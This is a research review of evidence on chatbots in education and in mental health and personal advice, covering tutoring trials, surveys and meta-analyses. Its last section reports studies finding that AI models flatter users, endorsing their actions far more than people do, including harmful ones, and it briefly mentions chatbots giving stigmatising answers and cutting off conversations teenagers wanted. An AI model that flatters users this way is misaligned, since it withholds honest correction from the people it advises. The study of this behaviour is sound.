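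The researchers assigned whole classes to textbooks and notes alone, to a chatbot called GPT Base, or to one called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base had instructions to tutor pupils and follow their requests. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints but never the full answer, and teachers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

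In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically give the finished equation, while GPT Tutor would ask what the pupil had tried or what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores as shares of the available marks. Each chatbot figure in the table is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

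| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base probably lowered exam scores, but by how much is less clear. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.4-point loss runs from about 1 to 10 points, and a simpler comparison the researchers planned in advance gives a loss of 3.5 points. Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as the textbook group, but there was no detectable difference between the two groups on the exam.

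### Copied answers

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by misleading pupils with its mistakes or by doing the work for them. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues think copying did more damage than GPT Base's mistakes. Where GPT Base tended to use a wrong method, its users did worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam question. Its arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high school pupils should find arithmetic slips easier to spot. Both results suggest that many pupils copied solutions without following them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same analysis implies an exam loss of about 3.5 points on problems GPT Base always got right, and that estimate is not statistically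 distinguishable from zero.

The pupils' messages are stronger evidence. In the fourth session, 36% of opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, 26% just repeated the question, and only 9% asked for help solving the problem. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by then was the pupil's own attempt at an answer (24%), and pupils sent more messages per problem. So the guardrails led pupils to ask more and better questions, yet their exam scores were no higher than those of pupils with no chatbot.

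Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, so they had little chance of correcting the habit themselves. Those with GPT Tutor rated their own exam performance higher than the textbook group rated theirs, but scored no better.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did. This would help pupils who read the explanations, while those who copy the answers would mainly get higher practice marks.

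### Poor help-seeking without a listener

The Turkish pupils could ask GPT Base privately for either an explanation or an answer, and most wanted the answer. They had a good reason, because practice marks counted towards their grades. But researchers had seen the same behaviour in software long before ChatGPT.

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that sets problems, checks the student's steps and offers hints on request. The hints often become more specific until the last one nearly gives the solution. Students ask for a hint by pressing a button, so there is no lecturer to think less of them for asking. According to Vu and colleagues, who cite Aleven and colleagues (2003) and Marwan and colleagues (2020), students who can get hints on demand often use them to reach the answer. Gray and Hobbs cite the same work by Marwan and colleagues for the opposite problem, that novice programmers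 avoid help they need.

Some students leave a help button unused because they don't notice that they are stuck. Others want to solve the problem alone, or feel that needing a hint is a failure even if nobody knows about it. These reasons explain the behavior better than embarrassment in front of others does, and a chatbot does not remove any of them.

How often students ask for finished answers varies a great deal. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) analyses the chats of 98 adolescents with an AI tutor. On average, 75% of a student's requests were instrumental (seeking help to learn) and 25% were executive (seeking finished answers). An AI sorted the requests, and the researchers had not finished checking its work. Nearly 70% of the students had said beforehand that they wanted the AI to check their understanding, but only 16% of requests were for any kind of checking.

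Surveys from 2026 give only a rough idea of which students seek which kind of help. *Help-Seeking 2.0* reports that American students in science and engineering sought more executive help from AI if they had low expectations of success, had little interest in the subject and felt that the work demanded a lot of them. Students who thought the material would be useful tended to seek instrumental help. These answers concern the course more than the helper, so a less intimidating helper may not change them. However, *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, a survey of 1,015 American students, found that students' attitudes to AI, their beliefs about what others expected of them and their sense of control over using AI did not significantly predict either kind of help-seeking.

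Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026) measured fear of asking for help in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, a survey of 236 students on a university database course in spring 2025, though the main analysis seems to include only 137 of them. Students who felt more threatened by asking for help used AI more often (a standardised coefficient of 0.22) and for more kinds of work (0.24), even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge, hours of study and other differences. The survey does not show whether these students ask AI for explanations or for answers. In Butler's experiment with schoolchildren, those who worried about looking incapable were also the most likely to cheat, which suggests that the students who gain the most from a private helper may also be the most tempted to misuse it.

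### What cheaper questions are worth

The argument that private help aids learning depends on three steps. Students ask more because asking is less embarrassing, enough of the extra questions seek an explanation and not just an answer, and the explanations teach students something they can use later without help. The Turkish experiment shows that the later steps can fail even when students ask a great deal.

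A simple formula helps to show what this means for different students:

exam marks gained = (instrumental questions × marks gained from each) − (executive questions × marks lost to each)

The loss occurs because students who copy skip practice. The numbers in the following example are invented. Each instrumental question adds 0.6 marks to the final exam, whether a person or a chatbot answers it, and each executive question subtracts 0.1. A confident student and a hesitant one each spend a term asking only people for help, or a term asking only a chatbot.

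| Student and source of help | Instrumental questions | Executive questions | Exam marks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, people | 9 | 1 | 5.4 − 0.1 = 5.3 |
| Confident, chatbot | 8 | 12 | 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 |
| Hesitant, people | 2 | 0 | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 |
| Hesitant, chatbot | 8 | 12 | 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 |

With the chatbot, the confident student asks twice as often but gains 0.18 marks per question, down from 0.53, and ends up 1.7 marks worse off. This student would do better than before only if at least 11 of the 20 questions were instrumental. The hesitant student asks the same questions but ends up 2.4 marks better off, because without the chatbot they would hardly ask at all.

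In a class with two confident students for every hesitant one, the average falls by about a third of a mark. If a trial reported only that average, the chatbot would appear slightly harmful, even though it helped a third of the class considerably. The example assumes that hesitant students, once free of embarrassment, ask the same mix of questions as confident ones, which nobody has established.

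### When students with AI learned more

Ordinary chatbots do not always lower later scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher both times, though their advantage was smaller after a week. It lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

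The Turkish result may have gone the other way because the exam tested the skill that GPT Base had exercised for the pupils. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, report that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, so handing the writing to AI may have freed time to learn about the topic.

Students chose for themselves how to use the AI, and careful students might have remembered more in any case, so these results don't show that using it as a tutor is enough. The same doubt applies to *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), which describes an experiment with 318 university students. The experiment assigned access to the AI at random, but students still decided how to use it. Those who questioned the AI actively and critically scored higher than the group without it, while those who engaged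 little with it did no better and sometimes did worse.

The cybersecurity course that Tompkins and colleagues studied has the most detailed record of how students ask for help. The researchers used 142,526 messages to sort conversations with the course's AI tutor by style. In proactive conversations, students asked focused questions, while in reactive ones they tended to start out confused and kept pasting in code and error messages. The rest were short exchanges with a single purpose. Outright requests for the solution were rare overall, but 25.8% of reactive conversations contained at least one, compared with 11.8% of proactive ones.

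Students in proactive conversations completed their challenges at least as often as those in reactive ones in all nine modules. The gap was under 1% in the introductory material and reached 14.3% in the most advanced. Tompkins and colleagues do not claim that the style of asking caused this. A student who understands how memory works can ask a focused question about a memory error, and is also more likely to solve the challenge. Students could also use the tutor throughout, so their completion rates are more like the practice scores in the Turkish experiment than the exam scores.

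### Help that pupils did not have to request

In two recent trials, researchers avoided the problem of poor questions by giving pupils help they did not have to ask for. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, and Eedi is a mathematics platform with human tutors who answer by chat.

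When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform automatically offered help. It gave some pupils a written hint and put others into a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random. A human tutor checked each message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it. Tutors approved about three quarters of these messages with at most a tiny edit.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
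|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second outcome matters more because it involves a new topic and no help. The intervals around the two tutoring figures overlap (55.8% to 65.4% for human tutors and 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM), and the 5.5-point difference between them could be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out that it was no better. Both kinds of tutoring probably worked better than the hint.

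The comparison also slightly overstates how well LearnLM would work as a stand-alone tutor. Supervisors made 44.3% of their edits to keep the conversation moving, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Without a supervisor, more pupils might have given up. Because a person read the conversation in both cases, the trial also can't show whether pupils learn more when no one else is reading.

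Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed what pupils worked on next. Some of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish experiment. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, everyone had the same chatbot, which held back answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each new problem as follows:

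1. It estimated how well the pupil had mastered the topic, how fast they were learning and how far they could get.
2. After each problem, it revised the estimate, using the number of serious attempts the pupil had needed and the quality of their questions to the chatbot.
3. It simulated many possible sequences of further problems, picked the one that promised the most progress and set the first problem in it.

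On a written exam without AI, the pupils with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part, mainly excluding those who dropped out or whom the organisers flagged for cheating. Dropout was similar in both groups. Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial did not measure the effect of the chatbot itself.

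The software inferred each pupil's ability from how they asked for help, much as pupils fear a teacher will. This is odd for anyone who likes chatbots because they don't judge, though the software used its inferences only to choose the next problem, which is perhaps the most harmless use of such a judgment.

### Homework over months and years

Trials usually last from an hour to a term, and in most of them pupils use AI under supervision. Data from ordinary schoolwork cover longer periods but provide weaker evidence about causes.

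In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), the economists Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared those who took up AI at different times. After taking it up, pupils scored 18% higher on homework and finished it in 30% less time. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

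This is the Turkish pattern on a much larger scale, and the losses are surprisingly big. However, these pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI. If some of them turned to it because they had begun to struggle, their scores would have fallen anyway, and the estimates would overstate the harm from AI. Still, a trial lasting a few weeks could easily miss a loss that takes two years to appear.

American data suggest that students also practise less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. The time college students spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students,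 and the researchers found no change for fifth graders. AI is the most likely explanation, because laziness or a better search engine would not obviously affect only the word problems.

### What the reviews can settle

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, reviewed the evidence in November. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their repository, only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of those concerned tools for students. Students seemed to learn more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In several studies, as in Turkey, students enjoyed learning with AI more but did not learn more. They found no evidence on whether gains last beyond the short term.

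A meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues (2026), described by Vu and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies that compared AI feedback with human feedback. On average, learning and students' ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly between the two, but results varied widely from study to study. In a Java course that Er and colleagues studied, for example, students who got their instructor's comments improved their work more than those who got GPT-4's, although they did not know which they had received. The average is therefore little help to a lecturer deciding what to do in a particular course.

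*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, looked for explanations for such variation. It found no significant differences by subject, course length, task type or model version. These factors may still matter, because pooled studies often differ in so many ways at once that the effect of any one factor is hard to detect.

Faults in individual studies also affect pooled estimates. Chung and colleagues examined a meta-analysis of 51 experiments, which found that ChatGPT had a positive effect on average. Of the 44 studies that measured learning performance, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had about 36 students.

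Wang and colleagues write that recent meta-analyses of AI and test scores have been "questioned or even retracted", and cite Deng and colleagues (2025). They do not name the retracted papers, and it is unclear from their wording whether Deng's is one of them. Vu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, dated 2024, as sound evidence that ChatGPT improves motivation. Until it is clear which papers have been retracted, a large average effect from a meta-analysis deserves less trust than a single well-run trial that ends with an exam.

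### Students who are afraid to ask

Researchers have measured each part of the chain from easier asking to learning, but in different students and with very different methods.

| Link | Measured by | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of asking people and use of AI | Luik and colleagues | Survey; students reported their own use |
| Design of the chatbot and what students ask | Bastani and colleagues | Random assignment; message logs |
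| Kind of question and later score without AI | Contractor and Reyes | Trial, but students chose how to use AI |
| Access to AI and later score without AI | Bastani and colleagues; Contractor and Reyes | Random assignment |

None of these studies shows that students learned by asking a chatbot questions they would have been too embarrassed to ask a person. The Turkish experiment cannot show this because pupils logged in under their own student IDs with a teacher in the room, and the researchers did not measure how they felt about asking.

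No trial appears to report exam results separately for students who are anxious or avoid asking for help, though these would be the most useful evidence. Walker and colleagues also found little evidence on which students benefit most from AI.

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, come closest. They tested an AI tutor for mathematical proofs with 148 students, combining a chatbot with a tool that commented on students' draft proofs. Students with access did better on homework but not significantly better on exams. However, students with less confidence in their ability tended to use the proof-reviewing tool more often, and frequent use was associated with higher final exam scores. This is consistent with the tutor helping students who otherwise hold back. But students can lack confidence in their proofs without fearing anyone's opinion, and those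 who submitted many drafts may have scored higher because they worked harder. Students also had to attempt a proof before the tool could comment on it.

Bastani and colleagues found that the chatbot's effect on exam scores did not clearly differ by pupils' earlier grades, access to private tutoring or hours of study. Their survey also asked how much pupils participated in class. Comparing the exam results of pupils who rarely spoke up with those of pupils who often did would be a crude test, without a new experiment, of whether quiet pupils gain more from a chatbot, or lose less.

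## Young adults who bring mental health problems to a chatbot

Someone who hides depression may go without treatment. Many young adults now take such problems to a chatbot. In *Generative AI chatbot use for mental health support*, published in JAMA Network Open in late 2026, Russell and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reported in *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026) that 34.1% of them had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% had done so in the past month.

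Recent users were in worse mental health than the other young adults. Their adjusted odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms were 2.29 times as high for depression and 1.88 times as high for anxiety. Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 30% of the other young adults had these depression symptoms (an invented figure), a ratio of 2.29 would put the share among recent users at about 50%.

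Recent users were also 50% more likely to turn to friends and 63% more likely to turn to family. But the Russian doctor Хусаинов (2026) notes in *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой* that they were no more likely than others to go to a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist.

Other surveys also find more chatbot use among people in distress. In a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, described in University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026), those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adults of all ages who use generative AI have sought help with their mental health from it, including almost half of users in severe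 distress. People who feel bad probably go looking for help, but these surveys can't rule out that some chatbot conversations make people feel worse.

It is harder to say how fast this use is growing. The Ukrainian report compares the 34.1% with earlier estimates of 22.2% for 2024 and 24.1% for 2025, but surveys in this field differ in whom they ask and what they count. For example, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* covered people aged 12 to 21 and asked whether they had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. A 13-year-old who asked a chatbot about a quarrel would count there but would be too young for the newer survey.

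### Replacing care or adding to it

Some clinicians warn that AI could eventually replace human counsellors, according to *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. The finding that chatbot users see professionals as often as other people do doesn't settle the matter, because it is compatible with very different effects. Suppose that 30 of every 100 recent users and 30 of every 100 other young adults see a professional. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways in which the users could have arrived at that figure.

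| Effect of the chatbot | Would have seen a professional anyway | Put off by the chatbot | Encouraged by the chatbot | See a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Replaces care | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Leads to care | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A one-time survey records only the last column. The second row is plausible because recent users have more symptoms, and people with more symptoms usually have more reason to see a professional. The third is plausible because people may turn to a chatbot when they can't afford a therapist or dread meeting one. Researchers can compare users with non-users who have similar symptoms, but they would also need to know how willing and able each person was to get professional help before the chatbot was available.

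A survey of a slightly younger group had a contrasting result. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. The resulting paper in JAMA Pediatrics, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), reports that those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with those who had not. Those who did both were evidently not using the chatbot to replace medical care completely.

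The two surveys may not conflict. A physician can be a family doctor whom a 15-year-old sees because a parent made the appointment, while a 22-year-old usually has to find and pay for a therapist alone. A young person who has seen a doctor may also use a chatbot while waiting for a specialist.

Many people receive no mental health care that a chatbot could replace. In the year before the earlier survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression, and 40% of those received no mental health care. A user may lose a good deal by talking to a chatbot instead of a therapist, but someone who would otherwise have told nobody loses little, provided the chatbot does no harm.

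To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask the same people every month for a year about their symptoms, their chatbot use and any care they received. If people tended to cancel or postpone appointments after they started using a chatbot, that would suggest the chatbot was replacing professional care. A better test would be to offer a randomly chosen half of a large group free use of a chatbot and count how many in each half saw a professional over the next year.

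### Judgment, cost and the hour of the night

Russell and colleagues also asked users how they saw chatbots. The most common answer, given by 58.4%, was that chatbots were available at any time. Almost half (49.6%) felt less judged by chatbots than by people, and 35.9% said chatbots cost less than professional therapy. John-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University, who led the research, likewise blames embarrassment, expensive treatment and the difficulty of getting an appointment.

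Since the first two figures add up to 108%, at least 8% of users must have given both answers, and the overlap is probably much larger. The figures don't show which advantage mattered most to each person. Someone might appreciate that a chatbot doesn't judge them but have opened it only because it was available at three in the morning. Still, 49.6% of users is about one in six of all the young adults surveyed, so relief from judgment is at least common.

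Where users sought help is more informative. They sought more help from friends and family as well as from chatbots, but not more from professionals. If they had used chatbots mainly because they feared judgment, they might have avoided friends and family too, whose opinions matter a great deal to most people. Unlike therapists, friends, family and chatbots are free and usually easy to reach. This suggests that cost and access mattered more than fear of judgment, although people may tell a friend about a break-up and save a more shameful problem for the chatbot.

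Fear of judgment was the most common motive among people who signed up for Clare, a mental health chatbot that users talk to by phone. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, surveyed 527 adults who had answered online advertisements for Clare. Respondents could choose several motives from a list.

| Motive for using Clare | Share |
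|---|---|
| Avoiding the embarrassment of discussing problems with a human | 35.7% |
| Getting advice regardless of one's appearance | 35.3% |
| Less travelling | 20.5% |
| Anonymity | 19.6% |

Only about half as many people chose anonymity as chose avoiding embarrassment. This makes sense if people fear another person's reaction, as the label experiments suggest, because a therapist who doesn't know a client's name can still look shocked.

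But Clare's users were an unusual group. Their average age was 36, 86% counted as lonely, and 84% scored high enough on a short questionnaire to be considered at risk of social anxiety disorder, a condition in which people intensely fear being judged. Their wish to avoid embarrassment is therefore unsurprising. Even so, 64% would prefer traditional psychotherapy to online help in a crisis.

Avoiding embarrassment did not keep people using Clare for long either. Of the original 527, 348 rated their bond with it a few days later, 53 completed the study's requirements at four weeks, and 21 did at eight. Those who left were more distressed than those who stayed, and some may simply have tired of the questionnaires. Among the 53, average calls fell from 1.77 in the first week to 0.40 in the fourth. Clare's maker is among the researchers' affiliations and would presumably have preferred a better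 result.

People who ask chatbots about health in general often have motives that have little to do with shame or cost. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. The reasons people gave included making their own diagnoses and learning more about lab results or treatments. Someone with lab results has usually already seen a doctor, so in these cases the chatbot often adds to their care. Researchers can't learn much about stigma from surveys whose "health use" category includes both people who want to understand a cholesterol test and people who have never told anybody about their panic attacks.

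### Not wanting to be a burden

Besides fearing judgment, people may avoid asking others for help because they don't want to be a burden. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) found both worries in interviews with 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves. The researchers did not require parents' consent, because that would have excluded teenagers who had not told their parents. They excluded anyone at severe risk of suicide.

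Many of these teenagers told AI things they would not normally share with other people. One used a chatbot when they wanted to talk to somebody but "can't bother them with minutiae". The same teenager said, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." They felt that nobody could expect another person to listen that much.

People can worry about being a burden even when the listener is kind. A depressed person may know that a friend would never think less of them, but also that the friend has to get up for work. The burden also grows with repetition. Telling a friend for the first time may be frightening, but the friend will probably be glad to know. By the tenth late-night message about the same problem, the friend already knows the embarrassing parts, and the sender may hold back only out of consideration. This could be one reason why recent chatbot users in the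 young adult survey also talked more to friends and family. They may tell a friend the main facts and use a chatbot when they want to talk about the same problem every day.

Experiments that measure only fear of negative evaluation will miss guilt about taking up someone's time. A better test would keep the listener's opinion constant and vary how much trouble the listener goes to. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that the listener is a volunteer giving up an evening and the other half that the listener is on a paid shift. If people talk longer to the paid listener, guilt must play a part.

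The teenagers also feared what would happen after they told an adult. Therapists may have to tell parents that a child is injuring themselves. One teenager said that being under 18 had made them careful for almost all their time in therapy, and another found it terrifying that the people they told would have to tell others. These teenagers feared losing their privacy, since even a therapist who thought no less of them might still have to tell their parents. A chatbot seems safer in this respect, although the user can't see what the company does with the conversation.

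Nine of the 21 were in therapy at the time, and three of those nine had not told their therapist about the self-injury. A survey would count all nine as receiving professional help. If any of the three discussed self-injury only with a chatbot, the chatbot would have replaced part of their care even though they were still in therapy.

The interviews can't show how common any of these motives is. The teenagers also complained of generic or incorrect answers, and some found that safety restrictions cut off conversations they wanted to have. Several were embarrassed about using AI at all. One introduced the subject with "I'll admit it", and another with "This is really dumb". In the JAMA Pediatrics survey, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), although 91.7% had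 found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

People who use chatbots for mental health support may have good reason to expect disapproval. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports Pew's finding that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid embarrassment may therefore feel a smaller embarrassment about using it, and keep that private too.

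### What others think and what one thinks of oneself

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of stigma. People who experience anticipated stigma expect others to look down on them for having a problem or seeking help, while those who experience self-stigma look down on themselves for the same reasons. A student who has panic attacks experiences anticipated stigma if she expects her flatmates to treat her as fragile once they know. She may also think that a stronger person would not have panic attacks, which is self-stigma, and she can feel this even if her flatmates are sympathetic.

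A student who talks to a chatbot avoids her flatmates' reaction, so it should help mainly with fear of others' judgment rather than with self-stigma. *As effective as you perceive it* (Hannah et al., 2025) found a similar pattern among ChatGPT users. Those who thought ChatGPT was more effective at supporting their mental health expected less judgment from others, but their self-stigma was no lower.

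The result resembles Beacon's, the course chatbot that made it easier for most students to get help privately but reduced anxiety in fewer of them. However, it is a correlation. ChatGPT may have eased people's fear of others, but people who were less afraid to begin with may also have been more open with ChatGPT and got better advice from it. A chatbot could still reduce self-stigma. If the student asks about panic attacks and learns how common they are, she may judge herself less harshly. A leaflet could do the same, though, so this benefit would come from the information and not from the lack of a human listener.

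### Telling a machine and telling people

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure is not destigmatization* that chatbots do not necessarily reduce stigma just because people tell them things they would hide from others. A man can describe his depression to a chatbot every night and still hide it from his wife, his doctor and his employer. Researchers usually measure how willing people are to confide in an AI, but stigma has declined only if people expect less judgment from other people, think better of themselves, or live among others who treat mental illness differently.

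Chen and colleagues apply this to the study in which service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form. The study did not test whether the service members feared their superiors' judgment any less. They may have feared it just as much but found the interviewer a safer place to report symptoms.

Chen and colleagues therefore separate stigma reduction from what they call stigma buffering, which protects a person from stigmatising encounters without changing anyone's attitude. They accept that AI can also reduce stigma if people design it to. In a small group of studies, chatbots told users about life with a mental illness or got them to take the perspective of someone who has one, neither of which happens in an ordinary conversation about one's own sadness. Afterwards, users blamed people with mental illness less, feared them less and were more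 willing to help them.

They add that language models can repeat the prejudices people hope to escape. Studies have found stigmatising responses about topics such as borderline personality disorder and drug use. Users who feel at ease with a chatbot may be especially inclined to believe these responses.

In experiments on choosing a listener, Shi and colleagues found that people who talked to a supportive stranger judged the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who talks only to a chatbot never learns this about people. They may feel better each time but remain just as afraid of telling a friend, which gives them a reason to go back to the chatbot.

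But a depressed person needs help now, and a chatbot can shield them from judgment long before attitudes in their family or workplace improve. Telephone helplines leave society unchanged too, and nobody would use that as a reason to deny them to people who are ashamed of their problems. More importantly, telling a chatbot can be a first step towards telling a person. Someone who has never described their symptoms can find the words in private and learn that the problem has a name and treatment. They can then face the frightening conversation without also having to work out how to describe their symptoms.

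The young adult survey gives this reply a little support, since recent users turned to friends and family more than other respondents did. Distress alone could explain that, because distressed people have more to talk about. But the finding is still evidence against the idea that the typical user confides in a chatbot and hides everything from other people.

Chen and colleagues allow that chatbots may make it easier to get screening or a referral, and both sides can accept that talking to a chatbot is not the same as reducing stigma, so they disagree less than it seems. For users, the important question is whether they go on to confide in a person, and that probably depends on what the chatbot is for. A general chatbot can keep chatting indefinitely, and one that tends to agree with its users may do little to encourage them to go elsewhere. Only 14.3% of Clare's users expected it to refer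 them to local contacts.

### A chatbot that ends with a therapist

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for common problems such as depression and anxiety, lets people refer themselves without seeing a family doctor first. Some services added a chatbot made by the company Limbic to the self-referral process. The chatbot is designed to lead people to a human. It asks about their symptoms and passes the answers to clinical staff.

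*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) studied 129,400 patients at services that used the chatbot and similar services that did not. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. For a service that used to get 1,000 referrals, that difference would mean 90 more people asking for treatment.

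The increase was larger in some groups that often have less access to care. With the chatbot, referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people. The second figure looks so large partly because few patients are non-binary. For example, a service that previously had 10 such referrals would get about 18 more.

Habicht and colleagues used software to sort written feedback from 42,332 people, and two themes stood out as possible explanations. Some people liked that no human was involved at that stage, which fits the idea that asking a chatbot for help is socially easier. Others said the chatbot had helped them realise that they needed treatment. That has little to do with fear of judgment, and a good questionnaire might have the same effect.

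The study is better evidence than the surveys on whether chatbots replace human care, because it counts people who actually asked for that care. But the chatbot was not assigned to services at random, so those that adopted it may also have been advertising more or trying harder to reach minorities in other ways. Several of the researchers also worked for Limbic. Independent researchers could address both problems by running a trial that introduces the chatbot in randomly chosen services.

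A referral is also only a request for treatment, and the patient still has to meet a therapist and say aloud what they typed to the chatbot. Someone who has avoided people out of fear may drop out then, or may find, like the participants who talked to a supportive stranger, that the listener is kinder than expected. Comparing how often people keep first appointments after chatbot referrals and after ordinary ones would show which outcome is more common.

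## Personal advice from a chatbot that rarely criticises

In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll on the use of AI for personal or relationship advice. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults. Of these, 21% used chatbots for such advice, rising to 42% among Generation Z. Among everyone who used chatbots this way, 54% found AI more helpful than their friends and family, and another 30% found the two equally helpful.

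The satisfied users therefore make up about one in nine of the adults surveyed. People who got bad advice have probably stopped asking, so the poll would not count them as users. Britons in general are much more sceptical, and only 12% in a YouGov survey thought a chatbot would give good relationship advice. The habit doesn't seem to be spreading very fast either. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) found that 18% of British adults online had already asked AI about personal problems by July 2025, though the two polls worded their questions differently.

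A bigger problem is that people may rate advice as helpful because it was pleasant to hear. A friend who tells someone to apologise may do them more good than a chatbot that takes their side, and still get a lower rating. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If chatbots are sycophantic, people who turn to them to avoid being judged may not be told when they are wrong.

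### Judging a person and questioning what they did

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister was pregnant and had asked her to keep it secret. The woman told their mother anyway, to cheer her up, and now her sister won't answer her calls. The woman asks whether she did anything wrong. The table gives three invented replies.

| Reply | Condemns her? | Questions what she did? |
|---|---|---|
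| "You betrayed your sister to make yourself popular. No wonder she won't talk to you." | Yes | Yes |
| "You acted out of love, and your mum needed good news. Your sister is overreacting." | No | No |
| "It makes sense that you wanted to cheer your mum up. But it was your sister's news, and she had asked you to wait. I'd apologise for that first and explain later." | No | Yes |

People who fear judgment are afraid of getting the first reply. The other two replies spare the woman that judgment, but only the third gives her a reason to apologise. In the label experiments, people seemed to relax because they believed nobody was listening, and they can still believe that when a chatbot disagrees with them. So in principle a chatbot can correct its users and keep its main social advantage.

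### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared 11 models with people, first on about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice. Among human replies that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

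These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up more than two thirds of a typical model's replies to the ordinary requests. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted those replies in other ways and found that models still endorsed far more than people did.

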